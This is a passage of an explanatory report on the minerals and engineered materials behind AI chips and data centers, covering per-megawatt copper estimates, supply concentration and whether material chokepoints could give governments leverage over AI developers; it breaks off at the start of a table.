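# Material constraints on AI scaling and their use in AI governance

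## What materials AI depends on and what each one does

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialized computer chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. The chips, the data centers and their power equipment depend on many mined and refined materials. Some, such as copper, are ordinary industrial goods. Others, such as gallium, germanium and very pure quartz, come from a handful of suppliers, and China has restricted exports of several of them since 2023. This raises the question of whether a shortage of some material could slow the growth of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, which need the most compute (processing power). It also raises the question of whether governments could use their control of a material to make AI developers keep to agreed rules.

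A material can be plentiful and still easy to withhold. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a data sheet from the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), estimated that the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminum, contains more than a million tons of gallium, which is over a thousand years of production at the present rate. Yet China produces nearly all of the raw metal and can refuse to sell it. Gold is scarce but hard to withhold. Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues (2025), in *Purer than pure*, a study of the materials that chipmakers buy, reported that today's mines yield around 3.5 grams of gold per ton of ore. But jewelers and banks want gold almost as pure as chipmakers do, and many refiners supply it. If a government refused to sell gold to chipmakers, they could mostly buy it elsewhere.

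A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output at a given time. If server makers are short of memory chips, more copper will not help them build more servers. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that one of them can deny it to others. Governance leverage is the ability to make others accept or follow rules on AI by controlling or monitoring something they need. A chokepoint gives this leverage only if refusing to sell, or watching who buys, changes what AI developers do. If developers can switch to another material at little cost, or if the refusal hurts phone makers long before it affects data centers, the supplier has a chokepoint but little leverage over AI.

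### From ore to grid connection

Silicon, the main material in almost every processor, has a long supply chain. It starts as quartz, a common mineral. Furnaces heat the quartz with carbon to produce silicon metal that is 98 to 99% pure. A chemical plant converts the metal to a gas and deposits it as solid polysilicon, which has about one foreign atom in a billion. A crystal grower then melts the polysilicon, dips a seed crystal into the melt and draws it slowly upward, so the silicon freezes onto the seed as one continuous crystal. Saws cut this crystal into wafers.

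Silicon metal is a refined element, while a wafer is an engineered material, a manufactured product whose usefulness depends on its structure as well as its composition. A country can have plenty of the element and still lack the product. Roussilhe and colleagues note that China dominates polysilicon but, on figures from around 2020, had almost no share of the market for single-crystal wafers. Indium phosphide crystals and the low-expansion glass cloth known as T-glass are also engineered materials, so a buyer would learn little about their availability from how much indium or silica the world has.

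Chip factories build circuits on the wafer and cut it into separate dies. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer joins a processor die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a small rigid board, the substrate. The finished chip goes onto a larger circuit board with its power regulators and a heat sink. These boards go into servers, which are mounted in racks, and copper and optical cables connect them. Transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the building can use.

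| Material | What it does | Where it ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon | Forms the transistors | Processor and memory chips |
| Germanium | Strains the silicon in some transistors; keeps light inside optical fiber | Traces in processors; mostly in cables |
| Gallium | Switches current in power converters; emits light or amplifies radio signals in other chips | Equipment around the processor |
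| Indium phosphide | Produces laser light that carries data | Optical links between servers |
| Copper | Carries current and heat | Fine wiring in the processor; heat sinks, boards, busbars and cables |
| T-glass | Keeps the substrate flat as it heats up | Chip package, under the processor |
| Helium | Cools wafers, reveals leaks, carries other gases | Chip factory; none in the finished chip |
| High-purity quartz | Holds molten silicon | Crystal grower's furnace; none in the finished chip |
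| Electrical steel | Guides the magnetic field in a transformer | Grid and data center power supply |

### Are AI processors made of gallium?

Most of the semiconductor chips that contain gallium are not AI processors, although popular accounts often put gallium there. FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025), a report from the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, describes the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train AI models as "containing gallium arsenide semiconductors". Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, wrote that advanced chips and data centers need gallium and germanium for "advanced circuitry". Some of the confusion may come from official material such as USGS's *Key Minerals in Data Centers* (2025), which groups both metals under semiconductors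 and microchips, next to a description of processors as the "brains" of a data center.

*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) reports an elemental analysis of the Nvidia A100, a 2020 GPU that companies used to train many of the large models of the following years. A laboratory took the module apart, ground the pieces to powder, dissolved them in acid and measured the light that each element in the solution gives off at its own wavelengths. One of the three acid treatments was specifically for elements that are difficult to analyze, including gallium. The laboratory found 32 elements, but gallium and germanium were not among them.

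The analysis would have been unlikely to miss a gallium arsenide processor. The A100 has about 1,350 square millimeters of silicon in its main package. The same area of gallium arsenide, at ordinary wafer thickness, would contain more than two grams of gallium, and the results include amounts as small as a few thousandths of a gram. However, the analysis covers only one product, and it left about 2% of the mass of the GPU die and nearly 8% of the mass of the power regulators unidentified, so it cannot rule out traces of gallium.

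Newer processors are still made from silicon. The finFET, a transistor with a raised fin as its channel, was the standard in high-performance processors for more than a decade, and *Construction of a FinFET* describes it as starting from a lightly doped silicon substrate. Its successor, the nanosheet transistor, has channels of stacked silicon sheets. Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Different About Next-Gen Transistors* concludes that the industry is in no hurry to abandon silicon. Even Benzinga's *Nvidia Biggest Risk Could Be a Mineral Nobody Has Heard Of*, an alarmed article for investors, places the company's gallium exposure in power delivery. Contrary to the common claim, AI data centers use gallium in the equipment around the processor, not in the processor itself.

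Germanium is a less clear case. Early transistors were made of it until high-purity silicon began to replace it in the 1970s, and small amounts are now used again. To make nanosheets, a factory deposits alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium to leave the silicon sheets suspended, so that germanium is not in the finished chip. Germanium can remain in other parts of the transistor. *Compressive Strained Si1-XGex Channel for High Performance Gate-All-Around Nanosheet Transistors* refers to silicon-germanium embedded at the transistor's two ends, where it strains the channel between them and so improves the flow of charge.

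The A100 results do not show whether that chip contained germanium. A film of pure germanium 50 nanometers thick, covering all the silicon in the package, would weigh less than half a milligram, roughly a tenth of the smallest amount that Falk and colleagues list. Some advanced processors do contain germanium, but in tiny quantities compared with those used in optical fiber.

The laboratory found that copper made up about 91% of the module's weight, or 1.37 kilograms, nearly all of it in the heat sink. The group of parts that includes the processor and memory contained 3.7 grams of silicon. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026), a life-cycle assessment, attributes nearly all of a card's depletion of metal resources to the heat sink, circuit board and other base parts. Weight is a poor guide to what could stop production, because a manufacturer can redesign a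 heat sink far more easily than a transistor.

### Materials that chipmakers use up

An analysis of the finished product also misses materials the factory used up in making it. Roussilhe and colleagues estimate that the semiconductor industry now needs over 85% of all non-radioactive elements, many of which never end up in a chip. They call this a best estimate, since chipmakers keep their recipes secret and the team had to piece its list together from supplier catalogs, patents and a few company publications.

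Helium is the most discussed of these materials. The Compressed Gas Association's *The Gases Behind the Chips* lists thermal management, leak detection and process control among helium's uses. During many steps the wafer sits in a near-vacuum, where heat escapes slowly, so the machine feeds a little helium behind the wafer to carry heat into the holder. Helium conducts heat well and doesn't react with anything. It is also useful for finding leaks, because its atoms are small enough to slip through tiny gaps and ordinary air contains so little of it that a detector on the far side of a seal picks up a leak at once. Helium also serves as a carrier gas, bringing reactive vapors to the wafer without contaminating them.

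Data Centre Magazine (2026) called helium impossible to replace in these applications. Even if that is true, helium may not be a binding constraint. Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that chip factories kept working through the loss of about a third of world supply.

Crystal growers melt silicon in crucibles made of fused high-purity quartz because the container must withstand more than 1,400 degrees Celsius without melting or contaminating the silicon. The molten silicon slowly dissolves the crucible wall, so impurities in the quartz can end up in the crystal. Goodin (2026), in the USGS data sheet *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, found no economic substitute for high-purity quartz in most of its applications. The solar industry buys the same crucibles, so a shortage would affect solar manufacturers as well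 as chipmakers.

### The equipment around the processor

Electricity reaches a data center as high-voltage alternating current, but a processor needs direct current at around one volt. *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (Intal and Ebong, 2026) describes the series of converters that makes the change. The first stage turns alternating current into direct current, and the second lowers the voltage while keeping its input and output electrically separate. A third stage works from a 48-volt supply, and regulators close to the processor bring the voltage down to the level it needs.

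Each converter switches current on and off rapidly and smooths the result with coils and capacitors. Gallium nitride withstands a much stronger electric field than silicon, so the part of a transistor that blocks the voltage can be thinner and have less resistance. Gallium nitride transistors also store less charge, so they can switch faster and waste less energy. Faster switching allows smaller coils and capacitors, and less wasted energy means less heat for the cooling system to remove.

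Intal and Ebong find gallium nitride best established between about 100 and 650 volts. Silicon carbide is strong at higher voltages and power levels, and ordinary silicon remains competitive where cost matters more than size. A data center without gallium nitride would therefore still run, though it would probably waste more power and need bulkier converters. Manufacturers can also grow gallium nitride as a thin film on a silicon wafer, so a device need not contain much gallium. Both points probably make gallium less useful as a lever over AI.

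CSIS's *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, from a Washington think tank, lists uses of gallium arsenide in satellite positioning, precision-guided weapons, radar and smartphones, where it handles radio signals. In data centers, it is used mainly in lasers. Copper cables lose more of a signal as data rates and distances grow, so operators of large AI clusters are moving to optical links, in which a laser turns the electrical signal into light. Silicon emits light very poorly, so laser makers use compound crystals instead, with gallium arsenide for some short links and indium phosphide for the longer wavelengths that travel farthest through glass. Schnebele notes that indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some infrared lasers, but only at specific wavelengths.

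The light then travels along a glass fiber, which is probably AI's largest use of germanium. Germanium dioxide in the fiber's core makes light travel slightly more slowly there than in the surrounding glass, so light that strikes the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), also from USGS, ranks fiber optics first among American uses of the element, ahead of infrared lenses, solar cells and semiconductors. Telephone and internet companies also buy this fiber.

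Copper is used throughout AI hardware because it conducts both electricity and heat well. It forms much of the fine wiring inside processors, the newest of which have more than 20 layers of metal. It also runs through circuit boards, cables and busbars, the thick bars that distribute current to racks. In cooling systems, it draws heat away from the chips. Other metals can replace copper in some of these uses. For example, USGS lists both aluminum and copper as heat sink metals. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, also lists tin, which is used as solder on circuit boards. It cautions that there is little data on the materials in AI data centers specifically, as opposed to standard servers.

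Cloth woven from T-glass keeps the substrate under a large AI chip nearly flat because it expands little when heated. Silicon also expands very little, while an ordinary board of resin and glass cloth expands several times as much. As the chip heats and cools with its workload, that mismatch bends the package and can crack the solder joints. T-glass is made from common oxides such as silica and alumina, but it is hard to melt, draw into fine, even yarn and weave without defects.

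Electrical steel forms the cores of transformers, which change the voltage of alternating current. A transformer has two coils around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core back and forth, and the changing field drives a current in the second coil at a different voltage. Each reversal wastes some energy as heat. To reduce this loss, manufacturers add silicon, which raises the steel's electrical resistance and so weakens stray currents in the core. They also roll and heat the steel carefully to line up its crystal grains, so that it magnetizes easily along one direction. Iron and silicon are both abundant, but as with T-glass, buyers need the processed product.

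### Purity grades

The supply of chip-grade material is much smaller than the total supply because chipmakers need far purer materials than almost any other buyer. Suppliers describe purity by the number of nines, so 4N means 99.99% pure, or one part of impurity in 10,000. Roussilhe and colleagues put the silicon in wafers at 11N or higher, which is about one foreign atom in 100 billion. Silicates make up more than a quarter of Earth's crust, but only about 1% of the quartz mined in 2019 went to electronics. The team counted only 35 factories worldwide that can produce single-crystal wafers.

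The gap between ordinary and chip grade varies by element. Roussilhe and colleagues found it large for silicon, germanium and gallium and small for copper, but their comparison is incomplete because they could not find reliable figures for many elements. The gap affects supply mainly when closing it takes a separate industrial process. Gold refiners get from 4N to 5N with the electrolysis they already run, so the electronics industry can draw on the ordinary gold trade. Silicon needs a different plant for each grade, and each plant is a possible chokepoint.

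For quartz, purity can matter more than the size of the reserve. Goodin gives 99.99% as the usual threshold for high-purity quartz. In April 2025, China's Ministry of Natural Resources announced more than 35 million tons of high-purity reserves, and early tests reportedly reached 99.995 to 99.998%. Quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, exceeds 99.999%, so even the best Chinese result has at least twice the impurities. The type of impurity also matters, because buyers set limits for particular trace elements. Better processing might close the gap.

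The scarce step in gallium production is making primary gallium, the low-purity metal that comes out of an ore refinery. Schnebele distinguishes it from the high-purity metal that chipmakers need. A company in New York makes high-purity gallium, but from imported primary metal and factory scrap. A purification plant outside China therefore gives limited protection if nearly all the primary gallium it could buy is Chinese.

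### By-product metals

Gallium, germanium and indium are also by-products. Refiners recover them while producing other materials, so their output responds only weakly to their own prices. Gallium comes mainly from bauxite, which contains about 50 grams per ton, and to a lesser degree from zinc ore. Germanium comes from zinc ores and some coal. *Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts on the future contribution*, a study of solar power, put the share of indium that comes from zinc at about 95%. Some gases are by-products too. Helium is recovered from natural gas, and neon, which is used in the lasers of one common type of chip-printing machine, comes largely from plants that separate oxygen from air for steelworks.

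Germanium supply responds weakly to price because germanium adds so little to what a smelter earns from zinc. *Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts on the future contribution* gives about 7 grams of germanium for each ton of zinc, based on 2016 production figures. At Tolcin's average price for 2025, those 7 grams would bring in about $29, while a ton of zinc sells for thousands of dollars. Even if the price of germanium doubled, no smelter would process more zinc to get it.

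The flow of bauxite and zinc limits how much gallium can be produced, but many refineries recover none of the gallium that passes through them, and a high enough price can persuade some to install the equipment. Geopolitical Monitor therefore goes too far in concluding that gallium supply cannot expand on its own when prices climb. Schnebele put world capacity for primary gallium in 2025 at nearly twice actual production, most of it in China, and listed new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. How fast output could grow outside China depends mainly on how soon refineries can add recovery equipment and whether their owners expect the high price to last.

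## How much material data centers use compared with world supply

The simplest way to test whether AI could run short of a material is to estimate how much of it goes into one unit of hardware, multiply by the number of units that companies build in a year, and compare the result with world output or demand. The unit can be a processor, a server or a megawatt of data center capacity. The answers vary widely. In 2024, forecasts of the extra copper that data centers would need each year by 2030 ranged from 200,000 to 2 million metric tons.

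Estimates based on the metal in individual processors are small. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese language models, uses the A100 analysis by Falk and colleagues to estimate the metal behind ten training runs. The team assumed that a GPU lasts three years and assigned the models a fraction of the hardware equal to the fraction of that lifetime the runs used. The total was 307 grams of copper, less than a quarter of the 1.37 kilograms in one A100, along with 10 grams of iron and 3 grams of silicon.

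Frontier models take far more computing than that, but the bigger problem is that this count covers only the processor module. Counting by server includes a little more. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) gives about 1 kilogram of copper for a standard 15.8-kilogram server, less than a single A100 contains with its heat sink. Most industry-wide estimates count by megawatt instead, which also includes the wiring, cooling and backup power around the servers.

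### The IEA's estimates for 2030

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) widely quoted *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centers would need 512,000 tons of copper and 75,000 tons of silicon in 2030, each about 2% of world demand in 2024. The shares for rare earths and gallium are 3% and 11%. *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an article from the investment research firm the Oregon Group, reproduces these figures. The IEA's own summary puts gallium at up to 10% of today's supply.

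These percentages compare data centers' projected demand in 2030 with total world demand in a past year, so they are neither growth rates nor shares of the 2030 market. That market will probably be larger, which would make data centers' actual share somewhat lower.

The estimates depend on how fast data centers grow. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports that the IEA projects their electricity use will rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to around 945 in 2030, equivalent to adding about 10 gigawatts of constant load every year. If new data centers draw half to two-thirds of their rated power on average, companies would have to build 15 to 20 gigawatts of capacity a year, and the IEA's copper figure would come to roughly 25 to 34 tons per megawatt. This check is rough because construction in 2030 could be well above the average,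 but the result is within the range other analysts use.

The IEA's silicon figure is harder to interpret. Lux Research, a technology consultancy, estimates in *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* that data centers use about 30 tons of silicon per gigawatt. At 20 gigawatts a year, the IEA's 75,000 tons would be 3,750 tons per gigawatt, more than 100 times as much. The IEA probably counts silicon in alloys and other equipment as well as in chips. If 75,000 tons is 2% of world demand, total demand is almost 4 million tons, which must include silicon of every grade, so the 2% can't be used to judge the supply of chip-grade wafers.

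Gallium is the only one of the four materials for which data centers would be a large customer. Much of the capacity to produce primary gallium is idle, so existing plants could probably meet the extra demand. But most of those plants are in China, so they would help only buyers that China is willing to sell to.

### Copper per megawatt

One common estimate is that a data center needs 27 tons of copper per megawatt. Companies now build up to about 20 gigawatts (20,000 megawatts) of capacity a year, which would take 540,000 tons at that rate. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) puts world copper demand in 2025 at 28 million tons. A year of data center construction would use up to about 1.9% of that demand.

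The figure of 27 tons of copper per megawatt comes from a single data center that Microsoft opened in Chicago in 2009, long before the AI boom. *Metals at scale for AI at scale* (Allgood and Hulak, World Economic Forum) lists the site at 80 megawatts and about 2,100 tons of copper, or 26 tons per megawatt. The copper figure goes back at least to a personal blog post, *Inside Microsoft Chicago data center* (warnajith, 2010), which puts the copper used in construction at 2,400 tons. If those were US short tons, they equal 2,177 metric tons, or 27 per megawatt.

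Microsoft itself announced lower figures for the site's power: 30 megawatts of critical power (power for the computers), with another 30 prepared for later growth. Dividing the copper by 60 megawatts gives 36 tons per megawatt. Adding power for cooling and other overheads, which Microsoft put at 22% of the computers' use, raises the site's total to 73 megawatts and lowers the result to 30 tons per megawatt. If the 2,400 tons covered only the first 30 megawatts, the result would be 73 tons per megawatt. Estimates for the site therefore range from 27 to 73 tons per megawatt, depending on which megawatts an analyst counts.

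*Copper in Data Centers* (2023), from the Copper Development Association, an industry body, gives a range of 20 to 40 tons of copper per megawatt. The range follows from dividing its estimate of about 400 kilograms of copper per rack by a typical rack's power draw of 10 to 20 kilowatts. The interviews behind the study ended in February 2023, and AI racks now draw far more power. The association later added that a 120-kilowatt Nvidia rack contains over 300 kilograms of copper, or only about 2.5 tons per megawatt before counting anything outside the rack. Copper inside the rack evidently does not grow in proportion to the rack's power. The cables that feed the rack have to carry more current, so their copper should rise more nearly in proportion.

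S&P Global's *AI-driven copper boom 'overhyped'* (2024) reports that analysts at the bank Macquarie estimated only 4.2 tons of copper per megawatt because optical fiber is replacing copper data cables, while J.P. Morgan and Bloomberg Intelligence assumed 20 to 40. Macquarie's figure looks too low because the Nvidia rack would account for more than half of it, leaving under 2 tons for all the power distribution, cooling and grounding. In its 2026 study, S&P Global also expected fiber to replace copper between racks but put the saving at only 4 to 5 tons per megawatt.

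That study has the most detailed breakdown. It estimates 39 tons per megawatt for a typical AI training center, 47 for one in China and 21 for a cryptocurrency mine. Servers account for only 2 to 7 tons. Much of the variation comes from backup equipment. Cryptocurrency miners need none, most AI operators install one spare for each essential power component, and Chinese operators often duplicate all of them.

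None of these per-megawatt figures covers the wider grid, although the Chicago figure includes power connections near the site. S&P Global's totals appear to include the wider grid. The study projects that data centers will use 1.8 million tons of copper in 2030, when companies build about 28 gigawatts. Even if every new data center used the Chinese design, 28 gigawatts would take only 1.3 million tons. The rest is probably copper for power plants and transmission lines, which the study lists as a separate part of its calculation. This helps explain why S&P Global's total for 2030 is more than three times the IEA's.

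| Estimate | Tons per megawatt | What it covers | Copper for 20 GW (tons) | Share of 2025 world demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macquarie | 4.2 | Facility, with fiber replacing copper data cables | 84,000 | 0.3% |
| Allgood and Hulak, facility only | 12 | Facility | 240,000 | 0.9% |
| Chicago site | 27 | Facility and nearby power connections | 540,000 | 1.9% |
| Copper Development Association | 20–40 | Facility | 400,000–800,000 | 1.4–2.9% |
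| S&P Global, AI training | 39 | Facility with backup equipment | 780,000 | 2.8% |
| S&P Global, AI training in China | 47 | Facility with duplicate equipment | 940,000 | 3.4% |
| S&P Global, total for 2025 | 55 | Facility and, probably, its share of the grid | 1,100,000 | 3.9% |

Wood Mackenzie's *Data centre metals demand isn't an asset story. It's a grid story* (2026) gives a larger multiple, estimating that on-site generation and grid reinforcement raise total metal use to three or four times what the facility contains. Much of the additional metal is aluminum, the main metal in overhead power lines, so the multiple for copper alone is probably lower. Applying the full factor of four to S&P Global's 39 tons of copper per megawatt therefore gives a likely upper bound of 3.1 million tons for 20 gigawatts, or 11% of world copper demand.

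A mistake in units can distort the accounts more than any of these choices. In May 2025, Nvidia wrote in *800 V HVDC Architecture Will Power the Next Generation of AI Factories* that a one-megawatt rack could need 200 kilograms of copper busbar and that the racks in a one-gigawatt data center could need half a million tons. AIwire (2025) reprinted the claim. A reader on Nvidia's forum pointed out that a thousand such racks would need 200 tons, so the published figure was 2,500 times too high. A reply suggested that the writer had meant half a million pounds, or about 227 tons. Nvidia has since changed the text to 200,000 kilograms. At the original figure, 20 gigawatts of data centers would have needed 10 million tons for busbars alone, more than a third of the world's copper supply.

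The article was written to promote a design that needs less copper. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which thinner conductors can carry. Nvidia expects distributing power at 800 volts of direct current instead of 415 volts of alternating current to cut the copper in those conductors by 45%. It plans full-scale production for 2027. Copper per megawatt could therefore fall while forecasters still base their estimates on a figure from 2009.

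### Is the world running short of copper?

The price of copper rose from an average of a little over $6,000 a ton in 2020 to more than $13,300 in early January 2026, a record at the time, according to Mugglehead's *S&P Global predicts major rise in copper demand brought on by AI*. Data centers are only part of the reason. Tom's Hardware's *why copper markets are feeling the pinch* also cites mine disruptions in Chile, Peru and Indonesia. It reports that the International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, expected a global shortfall of about 150,000 tons of refined copper in 2026, while the bank UBS expected a deficit of more than 400,000 tons.

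Those deficits are smaller than most estimates of what data centers use, so a buyer with 2% or 3% of the market can turn a small surplus into a deficit and push up the price for everyone. The owner of an AI data center can usually still outbid a builder or a carmaker at the higher price, because copper is a small part of what the data center costs.

The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) projects a much larger gap over the longer term, with existing and announced copper mines falling about 25% short of requirements in 2035. The previous outlook put the shortfall at around 30%, but more projects are now on the way. Companies focused on copper raised their investment by 8% in 2025, while investment in critical minerals as a whole fell by 9%. The projection compares known projects with a demand scenario, so actual unmet demand could be smaller. High prices would give some buyers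 reason to switch materials and some owners reason to sell more scrap.

S&P Global projects that copper demand will grow from 28 million tons in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, with a shortfall of 10 million tons unless supply expands. Google and mining companies including BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan supported the study, although S&P Global takes sole responsibility for its conclusions. The IEA expects demand to grow by 7 million tons over the same period, about half as much. Wood Mackenzie expects demand to reach 42.7 million tons by 2035, but it starts from about 34.5 million today, probably because it counts scrap that S&P Global leaves out, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

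Even on S&P Global's figures, data centers are not the main cause of the copper shortfall. Their copper use rises from 1.1 million tons in 2025 to 2.5 million in 2040, and this increase is a tenth of the growth in total demand. If their use did not rise, the world would still be 8.6 million tons short in 2040. Electric vehicles add 3.7 million tons over the same period. S&P Global also expects developing countries to install as many as two billion air conditioners by 2040 and military demand for copper to triple. Its forecast for data centers assumes that they can get all the electricity they need, which is generous because the IEA thinks grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the capacity planned by 2030.

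Many of these other buyers can switch to aluminum more easily than data centers can. Aluminum has about 60% of copper's conductivity, so an aluminum cable must be thicker to carry the same current. Thick cables take up space and block airflow in a crowded server hall, where S&P Global sees few substitutes for copper. It sees more room for substitution in air conditioners, vehicles, buildings and transformers, where copper is a larger part of the cost. If copper became scarce, these industries would have the strongest reason to use less of it, and data centers could buy what they gave up. A physical shortage of copper is therefore unlikely, by itself, to become a binding constraint on AI.

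### The case that minerals will hold back data centers

Allgood, a managing director at the World Economic Forum, and Hulak, a partner at the consultancy Kearney, estimate that each megawatt of data center capacity contains 60 to 75 tons of minerals, mostly in power and cooling systems. They expect this figure to rise as AI facilities grow from about a quarter of capacity to more than 60% by 2035. They argue that this dependence creates risks beyond a simple shortage of metal: prices and access can change suddenly, equipment can arrive late, and many industries can end up competing for the same few metals.

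Allgood and Hulak are most convincing on late equipment. A finished data hall can stand idle for months while its owner waits for a transformer, and transformer makers are short of electrical steel. Multiplying tons of raw material per megawatt by total megawatts would not reveal this shortage, because electrical steel is a processed product. Allgood and Hulak also argue that because data centers buy so little of the world's metal, their operators have limited influence over what miners and refiners produce.

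Their copper figures are less convincing. They estimate that data centers and nearby power infrastructure could use over 4.3 million tons of copper by 2035. If that is a cumulative total, as seems likely, it comes to less than half a million tons a year, or under 2% of present world demand. They also cite industry forecasts of a 25 to 30% copper shortfall by 2035, but this would affect the whole economy, and data centers are better able than most buyers to pay higher prices.

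Lux Research reached the opposite conclusion, that shortages of critical minerals will not hinder new data centers. It assumed that capacity would double to 240 gigawatts by 2030 and estimated the materials needed by scaling up from a 100-megawatt reference facility. For nearly all of the materials, the estimate was 10% or less of annual world production. By its figures, solar power needs about 5,500 tons of silicon per gigawatt, compared with 30 for a data center. Lux Research argued that data centers would probably outcompete green technologies for supplies.

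The assumed growth is high enough, but the sources disagree about how much data center capacity already exists. Allgood and Hulak expect capacity to pass 100 gigawatts by 2030, while Lux Research starts from 120 gigawatts and S&P Global's figure for 2025 is already 151. The main limitation of Lux Research's estimate is that it counted only computing hardware and left out electrical and structural equipment. Allgood and Hulak say that this equipment contains most of the metal and is where the delays occur.

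The two sides disagree less than their conclusions imply. Lux Research also expects delays, but from local opposition and slow grid connections. Allgood and Hulak accept that data centers use a small share of the world's metal. Taken together, their positions suggest that the world will produce enough raw material for the data centers that companies plan, but that some of the products made from it may arrive too late. Those delays would depend on how quickly manufacturers can expand their factories, not on mineral reserves.

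### Why a small share does not guarantee supply

All of these accounts treat world output as available to any buyer. That is roughly true for copper in normal times, but not when a government decides who may buy. On the IEA's figures, data centers could need up to 10% of today's gallium supply by 2030, and China refines 95% of that supply. If China stopped exporting, refiners elsewhere would have only 5% of today's supply to sell, which is half of what data centers could need, even if nobody else bought any. Stocks, recycling and new plants would make up some of the difference, but how much would depend on their size and timing, which can't be inferred from data centers' share of world demand.

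Even a company that needs only a thousandth of the world's output of some crystal or gas has to stop production if its only qualified supplier refuses to sell and it has no stock or substitute. A small amount is easier to stockpile or smuggle, but a small customer can also be easier to cut off, since the supplier gives up little revenue by refusing.

For its 2026 outlook, the IEA ranked materials by their supply concentration, the availability of alternatives and their strategic uses. Gallium, germanium, tungsten and the rare earths used in magnets had some of the highest risk scores. Copper did not, although data centers use far more of it than of any of these materials.

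## How concentrated supply is and when a cheap input can halt production

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A market with one supplier scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which is between the scores for five and six equal suppliers.

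Gallium scores 9,804, close to the maximum. Schnebele estimates that China produced 900,000 kilograms of primary gallium in 2025, Russia 6,000 and Japan 3,000. The square of China's share, which is just over 99%, accounts for nearly all of the score, and Russia and Japan together add less than one point.

### The AI supply chain on one scale

Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of supply-chain concentration, places many steps of the AI supply chain on this scale, using figures available in July 2026.

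| Step | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Shares counted by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copper mining | 1,206 | 8.3 | Country |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Company |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | Company |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | Company |
| Primary gallium | 9,804 | 1.0 | Country |
| Leading-edge lithography | about 10,000 | 1.0 | Company |

Leading-edge lithography here means the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

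Some of these scores are more reliable than others. The gallium figure comes from government statistics, while those for memory, packaging and cloud computing come from market research firms. The cloud score uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity. The packaging score is the square of TSMC's 90% share and covers CoWoS, TSMC's own process. A definition that included rival processes would probably give a lower score.

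The table also measures concentration by company for some inputs and by country for others. The memory score matches market shares of 57%, 22% and 21%. Two of the three makers, SK Hynix (the largest) and Samsung, are South Korean, so counting by country would raise the index to about 6,600. If ten equal-sized Chinese companies produced China's gallium, counting by company would lower the gallium index to about 980. The country figure is more useful for export controls, because one government can refuse licences to every company on its territory. The company figure would be better for judging whether producers could raise prices on their own.

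Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steadily from AI models toward raw materials. The figures fit that pattern only loosely, because copper mining is less concentrated than cloud computing and a machine maker in the middle of the chain has the highest concentration score.

The result also depends on which stage of the supply chain an analyst measures. Schnebele reports that from 2021 to 2024 the United States bought 28% of its imported gallium metal from Canada, 22% from Japan, 18% from China and 16% from Germany. Those shares give an index of about 1,850, just above the antitrust threshold. But Canada and Germany produced no primary gallium in those years, so their exports must have come from imported metal or scrap. An American buyer that counted only its direct suppliers would miss most of its dependence on China.

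### Cost share and lost supply

A dominant supplier can raise its price, but the effect on the final product depends on the input's cost share, the fraction of the product's cost that the input accounts for. Suppose a product costs C to make and contains a quantity x of an input with price p. If the price rises by Δp and the manufacturer keeps using the same quantity, the product's cost rises by xΔp. As a fraction of the original cost, the rise is

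ΔC/C = xΔp/C = (px/C) × (Δp/p)

The term px/C is the input's cost share, so the percentage rise in the product's cost equals this share times the percentage rise in the input's price. If the manufacturer can switch to other inputs, the formula still holds for small price changes and gives an upper limit for large ones.

If a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 of some metal, the metal accounts for 0.01% of the chip's cost. A tenfold rise in the metal's price would add $9, or 0.09%, to that cost. Some real cost shares are almost this small. The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car, which implies a cost share of about 0.05%.

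Makers of expensive hardware can therefore outbid most other buyers when a material becomes scarce. The gallium market is small even at high prices. At $580 per kilogram, the average price of American imports in 2025, the world's annual output would cost about $520 million.

Companies earlier in the supply chain are less able to afford higher material prices. Gallium is a larger part of the cost of a gallium arsenide wafer than of the device a customer builds on it. A wafer maker with fixed-price contracts could lose money on a rise in gallium prices that would add little to the cost of its customers' devices.

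A manufacturer can outbid other buyers only if someone is willing to sell, and a government that refuses an export licence usually isn't seeking a higher price. Without $1 worth of the metal, the manufacturer in the example loses a $10,000 chip. The main danger with the minerals in computing hardware is therefore losing the supply, and their price matters much less.

### Reserves, mines and refineries

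If one country had nearly all the ore, other countries could do little about its dominance. To find out how often this happens, Akimitsu calculated the HHI separately for mining, refining and reserves, which are the part of a deposit that companies can extract profitably at current prices.

| Material | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
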